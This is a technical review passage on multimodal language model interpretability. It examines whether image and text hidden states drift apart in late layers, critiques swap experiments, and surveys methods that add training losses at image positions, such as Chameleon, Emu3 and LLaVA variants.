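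Shanbhag and colleagues used 100 captioned images to measure how far states move in PaliGemma-3B, whose 18 blocks they number from 0 to 17. The cosine similarity between image states in successive layers stayed high until about layer 10 and then declined, reaching 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. They also measured the length of each block's total update. Image and text states both received a large update in block 0 and small ones until block 6. Block 7 changed text states sharply but barely changed image states. From block 8, the updates to both grew, most steeply in the last three blocks, and in block 17 the text update was much larger than the image update.

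They conclude that image states don't change across layers, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers for the final block. The feed-forward update at image positions jumped to about 400 there and accounted for more than 80% of the contributions to the image states. A plot for text positions also shows a jump to about 400. How much an update of 400 turns an image state depends on the state's length, which the paper doesn't give.

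Models also differ in whether the final update is larger for text or image states. In Qwen2-VL-2B, it was about 140 for text states and 110 for image states. In PaliGemma2-10B, which has 42 blocks, the last block moved image states further than text states.

### Swapping states between layers

To test whether the changes in image states affect the output, Ghosh and colleagues ran a model up to some layer, replaced its image states with those from an earlier layer, left its text states alone, and let the remaining blocks finish the computation. They then compared the resulting caption or answer with the model's output without the swap. For captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the similarity in meaning stayed close to 1, the maximum, however many layers separated the two sets of image states. When they swapped text states instead, similarity fell steadily as that separation grew. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B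 gave similar results for both captions and short answers.

Shanbhag and colleagues made a more extreme swap. They gave PaliGemma-3B an image and the question "How many objects are in the image?", then replaced the states at layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities with and without the swap.

| Model | Image states swapped | Text states swapped |
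|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |

To see how different these values are, suppose the unmodified model gave one token all of the probability. With divergence measured in natural logarithms, a value of 0.20 would mean that the modified model still gave this token a probability of 0.82, and a value of 34.23 would mean a probability of about one in 700 trillion.

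Shanbhag and colleagues take the small effect of swapping image states as proof that those states change little or not at all. Results for the Qwen2-VL family suggest that this inference is risky, although they come from models of different sizes. Swapping image states made almost no difference to the 2B model, yet the image states of the 7B model lose nearly all of their original direction.

### What the wiring guarantees

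An image state can affect the next word only if a text position attends to it in a later block, whereas the text state at the last position goes directly into the unembedding. Replacing image states therefore has much less opportunity to change the prediction than replacing text states.

In PaliGemma-3B, block 17 is the last, so replacing the image states it outputs has no effect, for the same reason that their gradient is zero. Replacing the outputs of blocks 15 and 16 can affect the model's output only through attention in blocks 16 and 17. In blocks 0 to 15, text positions read the original image states, so they would keep whatever they gathered there even if the swap destroyed all information about the image. If the experiment replaced the blocks' inputs instead of their outputs, text positions would read replaced states in three blocks.

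The text swap has the opposite problem. If it overwrites the output of block 17 at the last position, the unembedding receives a state from block 4, and the prediction is the same as the logit lens gives at layer 4. The divergence of 34.23 shows that a text state cannot yet be used to predict the next word after five blocks, but it is weak evidence of how much the state changes in the late layers.

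The same asymmetry affects the longest swaps that Ghosh and colleagues made. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, two layers can be 24 apart only if the later one is layer 24 or above, which leaves at most eight blocks to read the replaced image states. Longer distances therefore give the swap fewer chances to have an effect, so similarity could stay flat even if image states changed a good deal. For text, a longer distance means the predicting position skips more of the computation.

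One result from PaliGemma-3B fits this explanation well. When Shanbhag and colleagues wrote early image states into the middle layers, the divergence rose from 0.20 to 0.89. They interpret this as a slight change in the middle followed by a return to stability. But more blocks read the image states after a swap in the middle, so we would expect a larger effect there even if the states changed steadily across the layers.

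Architecture alone can't explain why swapping late image states has only a small effect. In PaliGemma-3B, the last position's attention to the image peaks at layer 16, one of the few layers where the late swap could have an effect. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Liu and Wu found that text positions still give the image 22% of their attention in the last block, compared with about 4% after layer 18 in the 7B model. The small effect is therefore also evidence about the late image states themselves, but we need a control to know how strong that evidence is.

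### How to control for the wiring

The simplest control is to replace the late image states with states from the same layers for a different image. This puts the damage in exactly the same places. If $D_{\text{early}}$ is the divergence after inserting the image's own earlier states and $D_{\text{other}}$ the divergence after inserting another image's states, the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{D_{\text{early}}}{D_{\text{other}}}$$

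shows how much of the possible damage the early states cause. Suppose $D_{\text{early}}$ is 0.20. If $D_{\text{other}}$ is 0.25, the model hardly uses late image states, and the test is uninformative. If $D_{\text{other}}$ is 10, the early states preserve nearly everything that later blocks read. Neither of the two studies reports this comparison.

For text, a fair swap would replace only the states of question words and leave the predicting position unchanged. The question words, like the patches, could then affect the output only through attention.

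Ghosh and colleagues provide a partial control in another experiment, where they removed every image position after a chosen layer and let the model continue with text alone. Removing the image early damaged captions badly, and captions approached their normal quality only when the image stayed until the later part of the network. Single-token answers were less affected. A caption requires many predictions, and the model can use the image again for each new word, whereas a multiple-choice answer requires only one prediction.

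The removal results make the caption swaps more convincing. At depths where removing the image hurts captions but swapping in earlier image states doesn't, later blocks must be using the image, and the earlier states must be adequate substitutes. This is good evidence that image states are interchangeable over part of the network, but it is weaker for the last layers, where removal also does little. Removal is also a harsher test than substituting another image, because the attention that went to the image must go elsewhere, which can itself disturb the output.

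The counting question used with PaliGemma is a poor choice for the same reason. The divergence covers only one prediction, the kind of output that depends least on late image states. In the same paper, switching off the 20 attention heads that attended most to the image reduced the share of captions that an automated judge accepted from 83% to 66%, but the share of accepted answers to questions stayed at 68%. If the model answers about as well with much less access to the image, changing the image states for a few late blocks will probably not reveal much.

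In PaliGemma2-10B, Shanbhag and colleagues also tracked the score the model gave to the correct answer. Inserting text states from layers 2–6 at layers 38–41 lowered this score by 16.70, but inserting those from layers 18–22 lowered it by only 0.21. This complicates the contrast between image and text. Taken at face value, it means that text states in this model are also interchangeable between the middle and final layers, which would leave little for late blocks to specialize.

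I would not put much weight on these scores. A token's score can stay the same while its probability changes, because the scores of other tokens can change. The losses reported with them are also strange. Qwen2-VL-2B had a loss of about 19.6 before any swap, but giving equal probability to all of its roughly 150,000 tokens would produce a loss of about 12.

### Holding image states still

Liu and Wu modified LLaVA-1.5-7B so that image states could not develop normally in the late layers. They froze the model and took the image states after its first 18 blocks. A single new block, trained on the usual LLaVA data, transformed these states once. Text states continued through the next 13 original blocks without access to the image. The two streams rejoined only in the final block.

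Across six visual question-answering benchmarks, this model scored between 0.2 percentage points lower and 2.0 points higher than the original. Separating the streams after 12 blocks instead of 18 reduced the average by about 1 point. The full sequence of late updates to the image states is therefore unnecessary for these benchmarks. However, the new block could learn to supply in one step what the missing blocks would have added, so the result doesn't show that the original updates were small. The benchmarks also use short answers, which depend less on late image states than captions do. A conventionally fine-tuned version scored 2 points higher on BLINK, perhaps because some visual tasks need more than one late reading of the image.

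Liu and Wu also built a variant for comparison that resets the image positions to the same output of the new block before each of the last 14 blocks, so the text positions attend to an unchanging image state in all of them. This model scored between 0.7 points lower and 2.2 points higher than the original on the same benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B can evidently work with image states that stay fixed for almost half of the network.

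This variant would also be a good test of late re-separation. Its image states are the same at the start of each late block, so any change in the distance between image and text states must come from the text. Measuring $R$, the distance between the group averages relative to the spread within the groups, would show how much separation the text states can produce on their own. $R$ would need to be measured on the states that enter each block, because the block still updates the image positions before the next reset.

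### Text states passing by

If image states barely move, the movement of text states could explain why the two approach each other towards the middle layers and separate near the output. Suppose a text state starts at 0 degrees, the direction for its own word, and turns 15 degrees in each of six blocks until it reaches 90 degrees, the direction for the next word. If an image state stays at 45 degrees throughout, the cosine between them rises from 0.71 to 1 after three blocks and falls back to 0.71 after six.

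In a space with thousands of dimensions, a text state would almost never pass close to a fixed image state by chance, so this account needs a reason why image states lie near the path of text states. The resemblance between early image states and mid-layer text could be that reason. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) similarly reports that adapters place image vectors close to mid-layer representations and that the shallowest layers change these vectors little. Inserting image vectors directly into the middle layers was sufficient, and passing them through the earliest layers could reduce performance.

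That study also finds that some image positions hold nearly the same state whatever the picture shows. Averages over all image positions may therefore overstate how stable the informative ones are. A test of this account should track the informative positions separately.

If the account is right, late image states should stay close to text states from the middle layers, while text states in the same late layers move away. The evidence on whether image states stay in place varies a lot between models.

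| Model | Movement of image states | Do they stay nearly in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen language models of Krojer and colleagues | Often a cosine above 0.8 with their input until the middle layers | Yes, for the first half |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Cosine with their input falls to 0.10 | No |
| PaliGemma-3B | Small changes until layer 10, then growing ones and a large final update | Only in the first half |
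| PaliGemma2-10B | Final update longer than that of text states | Not in the last block |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Cosine of at least 0.92 from one layer to the next | Unclear, because small turns can add up |

Decoding also suggests that image states move in the late layers. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that image vectors in a LLaVA model built on Qwen2.5-3B matched words poorly at the input but often decoded to relevant words at the output. The language model must have moved them towards the output vocabulary, although no training target required it to.

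Liu and Wu give a rough idea of when this happens. At each layer, they measured how far the words favoured by the logit lens were from those favoured at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image states had covered half of this distance by layer 22 and text states by layer 23. In the 13B model, which has 40 layers, text states reached the halfway point at layer 26 and image states only at layer 33. So in the larger model, much of the change in the words decoded from image states happens when text states are already close to their final predictions. The unembedding can exaggerate small movements, so these results don't show that the image states moved far, only that they moved in directions that affect which words are chosen.

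Another problem is that text states may not change direction much in the late layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine between successive text states rises in the deep layers, so each block changes their direction less than earlier blocks do. Text states could still separate from image states if these small changes all point the same way, but nobody has measured this.

Finally, some measurements contradict the account in which text states move past image states and end up separated from them. Krojer and colleagues note that the cosine similarity between an image state and its closest text match typically increases in deeper layers. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* reports that image states already have a rich structure in the early layers and that text states develop theirs towards the middle. This fits the first half of the account, but the two groups then merge,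 as described earlier, instead of separating.

Text states probably move more than image states in the first half of many networks. In the second half, image states often move too. The full account is most plausible for frozen models with very long image vectors, but even for these we have no measurement showing the late separation it is meant to explain.

### Why a stationary image state does not reveal the cause

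If a model's image states stayed in place while its text states moved away, that would count against the version of the missing-loss explanation in which image states drift away. The missing loss could still matter, though. The image states might have stayed in place because nothing in training required them to predict anything, and a loss at image positions might have turned them into predictions, like the text states.

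Interchangeability is even less informative about the cause, because swapping only tests the parts of an image state that text positions read. Imagine that an image state changes from (1, 0) to (1, 10) in the late layers and that text positions read only its first entry. If we ignore the rescaling inside each block, swapping the two states has no effect on the output, even though the cosine between them is only 0.10. The result would be the same whether the change in the second entry moved the image state towards text states or away from them.

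A third possible explanation for slow movement is that image vectors are long, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. *The Unseen Bias* reports that in LLaVA-1.5, the average length is about 40 for image vectors after the adapter and 1.1 for the stored vectors of words. An update of length 5 at a right angle to each vector would turn the image vector by 7 degrees and the word vector by 78. In Kimi-VL, the two kinds of vector are closer in length, at 4.8 and 0.85, and the states turn at more similar rates.

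Training with a loss on text alone may encourage this difference. When Shukor and Cord trained adapters for frozen language models, the lengths of the states increased. Each block rescales a state before using it, so the loss does little to keep these lengths down.

*The Unseen Bias* tests the effect of length by adding a normalization step after the adapter, so that image vectors start at the typical length of word vectors, and then training LLaVA-style models as usual. Image and text states kept similar lengths through the network and turned at much more similar rates. The loss presumably still covered only text, so the lack of a loss at image positions cannot by itself make image states turn slowly.

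Vector length doesn't fully explain how fast states turn, either. In Ovis2.5-9B, which builds image vectors from a learned visual vocabulary, image vectors have a length of 64 and word vectors 1.4, yet both kinds of state turn at nearly the same rate. Something about how a model represents images can apparently compensate for the difference in length.

Measuring the late gap in the normalized models would test whether slow-turning image states cause the separation. If they do, equalizing the lengths should shrink the gap without any new loss. If the gap stays the same even though image states now turn as fast as text states, the two must be turning in different directions, and a difference in length would not be enough to explain the gap.

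## Models trained with a loss at image positions

If image states separate from text states because training applies no loss at image positions, then adding one should prevent the separation. Several research groups have added such a loss to models like LLaVA, and native multimodal models are trained with one from the start. These models are the closest we have to a controlled test of this explanation.

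Evidence so far counts against the simplest version of the idea that image and text states separate again in late layers because training puts no loss at image positions. The states stay furthest apart in Chameleon and Emu3, which are trained with a loss on image tokens, and mix in the late layers of LLaVA-style models, which are not. But native models differ from LLaVA in many other ways, so experiments that add a loss to an otherwise unchanged model would be better evidence. Such experiments have mostly aimed to make answers more accurate or image states more readable, and their reported results don't include the distance between image and text states at each layer.

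### Why the target matters

Suppose we add a loss at the $m$ image positions. Let $t_i(w)$ be the probability that the target gives to token $w$ at image position $i$, and $p_i(w)$ the probability that the model gives it. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{w} t_i(w)\,\log p_i(w),$$

and with a weight of $\lambda$ its gradient at the final image state, leaving out the final rescaling, is

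$$g_i^{L} = \frac{\lambda}{m}\,U^{\top}\left(p_i - t_i\right).$$

When the loss covers only text, the final-layer states at image positions receive no gradient. Adding a loss at image positions pulls each final image state towards the unembedding vectors of its target tokens. The gradient then flows back through every earlier block at the same position, without having to pass through attention from a text position. Any loss at image positions supplies the missing gradient, but where it moves the image states depends on the target.

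In a small example, each state has two entries, and the vocabulary contains two words and two image codes. Their unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "Red", (1, −1) for "Blue", (−1, 1) for code A and (−1, −1) for code B. All states start at (0, 0), where every token has a probability of 0.25. One training step with a learning rate of 1 moves each state with a loss to the unembedding vector of its target. If half the text positions have the target "Red" and half "Blue", the average text state moves to (1, 0). The image positions can have words as targets, codes as targets, or no loss.

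| Target at image positions | Average image state after the step | Distance from the average text state |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" or "Blue", equally often | (1, 0) | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Code A or code B, equally often | (−1, 0) | 2 |

In this example, a loss on image codes leaves the two groups further apart than no loss would. The example ignores changes through shared weights and assumes that words and codes have entries on opposite sides. Training encourages this arrangement when one softmax covers both words and codes, because the model must give a low probability to codes at every text position and to words at every image position.

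### Words for what the patch shows

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki use the name of an object as the target, in a method they call Logit Lens Loss. For an object with the name $v$, let $B$ be the set of patches inside a box that people have drawn around it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log p_i(v)\;-\;\frac{1}{m-|B|}\sum_{i\notin B}\log\left(1-p_i(v)\right).$$

They add it to the ordinary text loss with a weight of 0.5 and apply it only at the last layer.

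Both terms act along one direction, the difference between the entry for $v$ and the average entry of all other words, weighted by their probabilities:

$$d_i = U_v - \sum_{w\neq v}\frac{p_i(w)}{1-p_i(v)}\,U_w.$$

Training moves a patch inside the box along $d_i$ with a strength of $1-p_i(v)$, and a patch outside it in the opposite direction with a strength of $p_i(v)$. If "cat" has a probability of 0.001 at a patch, the strength is 999 times as large inside the box as outside it, before averaging over patches. The loss therefore acts mainly on the object's patches at first. A text position just before the word "cat" has the same target, so training moves that position and the cat's patches toward the same destination.

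Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the text loss alone and with an added loss at image positions. They froze the unembedding, so the entries for words could not move towards the image states. To see whether late image states had moved towards the right words, they divided the score of an object's name inside the object's box by the name's average score over the whole image. Adding the image loss roughly tripled this ratio, while the text loss alone did not improve it. On RefCOCOg, which tests whether a model can find the object a phrase describes, the overlap between masks made from these scores and the correct region rose from 51.1% to 60.2% in LLaVA and from 54.5% to 65.9% in Qwen.

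Accuracy also rose on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in the picture, from 90.0% to 92.4% in LLaVA and from 90.5% to 93.9% in Qwen. The gain on general questions about images was 0.3 points or less. No later block uses the final image states, so the loss can only have improved the answers by changing earlier image states or the shared weights. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence of where the final image states ended up.

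Some of the gain on POPE could also come from extra information, because the added loss uses the object's location while the text loss uses only "yes" and "no" answers. In Qwen, applying the added loss at layers 13 to 16 instead of the last layer gave 91.4%, and applying it at the top four layers gave 90.9%.

*DV-SFT* avoids drawing boxes by working with pictures of text, where each patch can take the printed word as its label. If a word covers several patches, only the last one gets the label, and the target is the word's first token. Because the image encoder mixes information between patches, the target also includes the other words in the picture:

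$$t_i(w) = \begin{cases} 1-\beta & \text{for the patch's own word,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{\beta}{|V|-1} & \text{for each other label in the picture,}\end{cases}$$

where $V$ is the set of labels and $\beta$ is 0.3. In a picture with the four words "stone tower gold clocks", the last patch of "tower" has a target of 0.7 for "tower" and 0.1 for each of the others. Without this smoothing, the method had little advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

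Before training, the average loss on these labels in Qwen3-VL-2B was 24.3, about twice what it would be if every token were equally probable. Most of the probability at the late image states was therefore on other tokens, although the most probable words there often describe the picture. This may be because the blocks turn a word printed in an image into a prediction of the next word, as they do with text. If so, the loss would train the image state at the printed word "Eiffel" to predict "Eiffel", while the text state at the same word has the target "Tower". Image states as a group could then move closer to text states, while the state for a printed word moved away from the state for the same word in text.

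*DV-SFT* weights the image loss at only 0.002, so it makes up about 5% of the total loss at the start of training, and reports that much larger weights do harm. The improvements over ordinary fine-tuning are small.

| Starting model | Kind of test | Text loss only | With word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Like the training data | 84.06 | 84.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Other data | 75.45 | 75.86 |
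| Qwen3-VL-8B | Like the training data | 88.71 | 89.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Other data | 81.71 | 81.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with an added image encoder | Like the training data | 74.04 | 74.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with an added image encoder | Other data | 58.48 | 59.43 |

Qwen3-1.7B is the most useful of these for testing the missing-loss explanation, because it was a text-only model until this training. The other two had already been trained on many images without the added loss, so any drift would have happened before the experiment began.

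### Targets from the model's own predictions

Most patches have no obvious one-word label. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Auto-regressive Modeling via Visual Tokens*, get around this by using a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary as the target. If $x_i$ is the adapter's vector for patch $i$, the target and loss are

$$t_i = \text{softmax}(W x_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{VM}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i\sum_w t_i(w)\,\log\frac{t_i(w)}{p_i(w)}.$$

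With a fixed target, the gradient is the same as for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$. It pulls the final image state towards a mixture of word entries.

Peng and colleagues first train the model with the usual loss on text. They then train the matrix $W$ to reproduce the words that the model predicts at image positions. In the last stage, they hold $W$ and the adapter fixed and train the language model on both losses. The target therefore approximates what the late image states predicted before this stage, and the loss mainly penalizes changes to those predictions. This is close to the restraint that is absent under the missing-loss explanation, although it can't undo any drift that happened before they trained $W$.

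The targets describe the pictures fairly well in the examples that Peng and colleagues show. Parts of a parrot yield "feather", and parts of a building yield "roof" and "window". Background patches often yield a comma, so the loss would also pull many image states towards the comma's entry.

With Mistral-7B as the language model, adding the image loss raised the score on MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images, from 70.0 to 80.6. With Vicuna-7B it rose from 64.3 to 65.9, and two of the nine scores fell. Some of the gain could come from extra training, because the full method trains on the same 665,000 examples twice, once without the image loss and once with it. The version without the image loss apparently had only one pass, since its Vicuna scores are identical to those in the same paper for LLaVA-1.5, which trained on such data once.

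Peng and colleagues also replaced each image vector at the input with an average of word vectors, weighted by $t_i$. With this change, the Vicuna model still scored 77.2 on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, compared with 78.9 for the normal version. This variant would be worth measuring layer by layer, because its image vectors start among the word vectors. If its image and text states still separated in the late layers, an initial distance between them could not be the reason.

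### Image codes as targets for LLaVA-style inputs

A model can also predict codes from a fixed list, as native models do. If $c_{i+1}$ is the code for the next patch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log p\left(c_{i+1}\mid \text{everything up to position } i\right).$$

According to Peng and colleagues, LaVIT adds 16,384 image codes to a language model's vocabulary. The gradient then pulls a late-layer image state towards the vocabulary entry for the next code and away from any words that have too much probability.

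ASVR, which *DV-SFT* describes briefly, keeps the usual image inputs and uses discrete codes only as targets. This is close to an ideal experiment for separating the two explanations, since it could change the loss without changing the image format. *DV-SFT* objects that predicting codes suits image generation better than image understanding. This mismatch is useful for studying the modality gap, because it would show what happens when image positions have a loss that doesn't train the model to predict words there.

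### Rebuilding the image vectors

Some methods set a vector as the target instead of a token. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ViCToR*, replace 75% of the image vectors with similar ones from a learned pool of 2,048 and train the model to recover the originals. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of replaced positions, $v_i$ the original vector and $\hat v_i$ the model's prediction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VTR}} = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\left\|\hat v_i - v_i\right\|.$$

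They add this to a caption loss with a weight of 10. Suppose that a matrix $A$ reads the prediction from the final image state, so that $\hat v_i = A h_i^{L}$. The gradient is then

$$g_i^{L} \propto A^{\top}\,\frac{\hat v_i - v_i}{\left\|\hat v_i - v_i\right\|}.$$

The loss moves the state until $A$ can recover the original vector from it. This loss doesn't involve words, so it can be low whether the gap between image and text representations is small or large. If the model used the final state as the prediction, the loss would move that state back towards the image's input vector, which in LLaVA-style models is usually far from any word vector.

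Xie and colleagues tested the caption and reconstruction losses separately and together, using a model built from Qwen2.5-7B. Adding reconstruction to the caption loss raised the MMBench score from 76.1 to 79.0 and the score on RealWorldQA, a test with everyday scenes, from 62.5 to 65.6. Reconstruction without the caption loss gave 75.4 and 63.2. When the model reconstructed pixels instead of vectors, its RealWorldQA score fell to 59.7, although the training loss was low. Whether supervising image positions improves a model's answers evidently depends on what the model has to predict there.

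ROSS, which Xie and colleagues name as an inspiration, also has the language model reconstruct visual features. It scored 53.9 on the MMStar benchmark, compared with 54.3 for their model. These are complete models from different projects, so the difference doesn't show the effect of either loss alone.

Xie and colleagues apply the reconstruction loss only in the middle of training. They then fine-tune the whole model on 780,000 instructions, apparently with the usual loss on text. Measuring the modality gap before and after this last stage would be a simple test of whether the lack of a loss at image positions causes drift. If it does, and the reconstruction loss had kept late image states close to text, those states should move away from text during fine-tuning.

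### Text features without a prediction

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, add a loss at image positions that involves no prediction. Their method, VISTA, uses sparse autoencoders trained on text, like those of Venhoff and colleagues, and penalizes the error with which they reconstruct image states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\left\|\text{SAE}_l\left(h^{l}\right) - h^{l}\right\|^2,$$

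where $M$ is a chosen set of layers and $h^{l}$ stands for the image states at layer $l$. The language model and the image encoder are frozen. The gradient enters at the chosen layers and travels back through the frozen blocks to the adapter, the only part that changes.

This loss encourages image states to be combinations of text features, without specifying which features a patch should have, and the caption loss encourages those combinations to be useful. Kravets and colleagues report that the share of strongly active features whose descriptions match the picture more than tripled on average. Subtracting a feature for one object from selected patches, or adding a feature for another, could remove or replace the first object in the model's answers. The features therefore affect the model's output, as they would in text.

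With the added loss, image states fitted the text features from the start in both Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without it, image states in Gemma models came to fit the text features in later layers, as Venhoff and colleagues had found, but in Llama they never did, although both language models were frozen and both adapters learned from a loss on text alone. The lack of a loss at image positions can't explain this difference, so it must come from the language models or the quality of their autoencoders.

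The modality gap can be large even when image states fit text features well. Image states could combine text features in proportions that text never uses, which would leave the average image state far from the average text state. An adapter could also reduce the fitting error partly by producing shorter vectors.

For objects whose features were active in Gemma-2-2B, Kravets and colleagues found that the most strongly activated patch lay inside the object's bounding box in 93% of cases with the encoder DINOv2, but in only 20% with CLIP, which LLaVA uses. A patch of background could activate "cat" because there was a cat elsewhere in the picture. This affects word targets too, because CLIP's vectors may not locate objects precisely enough for a loss that assigns each patch its own word. That fits the finding in *DV-SFT* that smoothing the labels was necessary.

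| Study | Target at image positions | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilkhani and Latecki | Name of an object in the patch | Word scores at patches, and accuracy |
| *DV-SFT* | Word printed in the patch | Accuracy |
| Peng and colleagues | Mixture of words from the model's own predictions | Accuracy |
| Xie and colleagues | Original image vector | Accuracy |
| Kravets and colleagues | Approximation by text features | Fit to text features by layer, effect of features on answers, and accuracy |

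Only the last of these includes measurements at many layers, and they compare image states with text features rather than with text states.

### Native models keep image and text apart

Serra and colleagues used 10,000 captioned images to compare image and text states in each layer of native models, at randomly chosen positions. In Chameleon-7B and Chameleon-34B, the median cosine similarity stayed below 0.10 in every hidden layer. In Emu3, it started at about 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, a successor of LLaVA-1.5 built on Qwen2-7B, it also started at about 0.2 but rose to 0.5.

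They also sorted the states into clusters and measured how well the clusters separated images from text. A score of 1 means every cluster contains only one kind of state. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 at every layer, whereas LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the later layers. This result is harder to dismiss than a rising cosine because a shared offset doesn't change the distances that clusters depend on. The clusters could still have merged because the states within each group spread out.

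Late image states in native models also lose information about what the picture shows. Serra and colleagues took 100 photographs of each of 100 kinds of animal and measured what share of the 30 nearest neighbours of an image's states belonged to the same kind. In Chameleon-7B and Emu3, ordinary image positions held this information in the early layers and gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the share stayed above 0.4. Under the missing-loss explanation, we would expect the reverse, with image states losing their content when trained without a loss and keeping it when trained with one. Output specialization easily explains the result if we extend it to images, because late image states in a native model would then turn into predictions of the next code, which has little to do with the kind of animal.

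In native models, information about the whole image instead collects at the end-of-image token, which sits between the image and the text. To test how much the models rely on this token, Serra and colleagues stopped text positions from attending either to it or to the image positions. The caption scores below are for photographs from COCO.

| Model | Normal | End-of-image token blocked | Image positions blocked |
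|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Blocking the end-of-image marker damaged Chameleon's and Emu3's captions more than blocking all the image positions together. For Emu3's answers to questions, blocking the image positions did slightly more damage. The marker is a natural place for a summary of the image because the model switches there from predicting image codes to predicting words. Since so much information passes through this one position, the losses on words probably influence the patches less directly than in LLaVA, while the loss on codes acts on them at every step.

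These results show that a loss at image positions is not always enough to keep image and text representations together. In Chameleon and Emu3, image states are about as well supervised as text states, yet the two remain separate. The small example above suggests that this happens because the image codes have their own unembedding entries, so late image states and late text states move toward different entries.

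### How much else differs

Comparing native models with LLaVA may not be a fair test of the missing-loss explanation, because they also differ in starting weights and image format. The native models' tokenizers encode small local details of a picture rather than its meaning. Serra and colleagues name training history, the kind of image encoder and the task of producing images as likely contributors to the separation.

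Chameleon's image and text states are almost at right angles from the first layers onwards, long before either turns into a prediction. This early separation more likely comes from the separate input vectors for image codes and words than from the different targets for the final states, though the targets could help keep the states apart. Because Chameleon's gap is there from the start, Emu3 is a better example of late re-separation. The cosine similarity between Emu3's image and text states falls towards the end.

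Janus and VILA-U predict image tokens but started from pretrained language models, so they seem to separate the effect of the image loss from that of the starting weights. Serra and colleagues found that image and text states mix in the late layers of both models, as they do in LLaVA-OneVision. Predicting images therefore doesn't seem to force image and text apart. Janus is weak evidence for this because it uses different encoders for the images it reads and the images it generates, so the image loss probably never applies to the kind of positions that Serra and colleagues measured.

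VILA-U was designed to give image tokens some of the meaning that CLIP extracts. *UniFork* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses VILA-U's tokenizer and predicts its codes with a separate output network instead of adding them to the vocabulary. If VILA-U does the same, its words and codes never share a softmax, so an image state could encode the next code in some of its entries and still resemble text in the others. A loss on codes would then separate image and text in Chameleon but not necessarily in VILA-U.

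### Emu3 before and after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also compare models with the same origin, which removes many of these differences. They took 500 text prompts, generated a picture from each, and averaged the states for each picture and each prompt. Their measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is

$$A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{b=1}^{500}\frac{\left|N_k\left(V_b^{(l)}\right)\cap N_k\left(T_b\right)\right|}{k},$$

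where $N_k(V_b^{(l)})$ is the set of the $k$ pictures whose average states at layer $l$ are closest to those of picture $b$, and $N_k(T_b)$ is the corresponding set for the prompts. If the three nearest neighbours of a picture are numbers 4, 9 and 17, and those of its prompt are 9, 17 and 30, the overlap is two thirds.

In Emu3-base, which learned to read and generate images, this alignment rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, both when the model read an image and when it generated one. Emu3-Gen, fine-tuned from Emu3-base to generate images, had the same late fall. In Emu3-Chat, fine-tuned from Emu3-base to answer questions about images, alignment rose through all the layers.

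This is the closest available comparison to turning a loss at image positions on and off. Fine-tuning for question answering normally applies the loss only to the answer text, as Li and colleagues do in their own model. If the developers of Emu3-Chat did the same, removing the loss at image positions also removed the late fall, whereas under the missing-loss explanation, removing it should cause one.

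For generated pictures, Li and colleagues compared the image states at each layer with text states from the final layer only. Since the text states were the same in every comparison, a late fall in similarity must come from changes in the image states. They interpret the fall as the model recovering spatial detail that it needs to draw the picture. This is output specialization at image positions, and it led them to build a model with shared early layers and separate later branches for reading and generating pictures.

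I would give this comparison more weight than the one between Chameleon and LLaVA, but Emu3-Chat differs from Emu3-base in its fine-tuning data as well as its loss, so learning to answer questions could have restored the alignment by itself. Mutual nearest neighbours also do not measure the distance between image and text states. Adding the same large vector to every image state would widen the modality gap without changing any image's neighbours. Serra and colleagues measured cosines and clusters in their own version of Emu3-Gen, fine-tuned to handle both tasks. The same measurements in Emu3-Chat would show whether the distance shrinks when the late fall in alignment does.

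### The missing comparison

Nobody has yet varied only the loss at image positions in one model and measured the distance between image and text states at every layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B would be a good starting point because many other measurements of it exist. One could train several copies of it further on the same images and answers, for the same number of steps, each with a different target at image positions: no target, words that describe the patch, image codes in the same softmax as words, and image codes with a separate output network.

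The two versions with codes would decide between the explanations, because word targets should reduce the late gap under either one. If output specialization causes the gap, it should grow with codes in the same softmax and change less with codes in a separate network. If the cause is simply the missing loss, the gap should shrink in both versions.

A fifth version should use words from the labels of a different picture. This would pull image states towards the vocabulary without rewarding any knowledge of the patch. If the gap shrank as much as with the correct words, the general pull towards the vocabulary would explain the reduction. If it shrank only with the correct words, keeping the content of the patch would matter too.

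The measurements should use pictures that had no labels in training, and should track image states, question words and answer words separately. They should also include layers well before the last one, because a loss applied to the final state might close the gap in only the last block or two.

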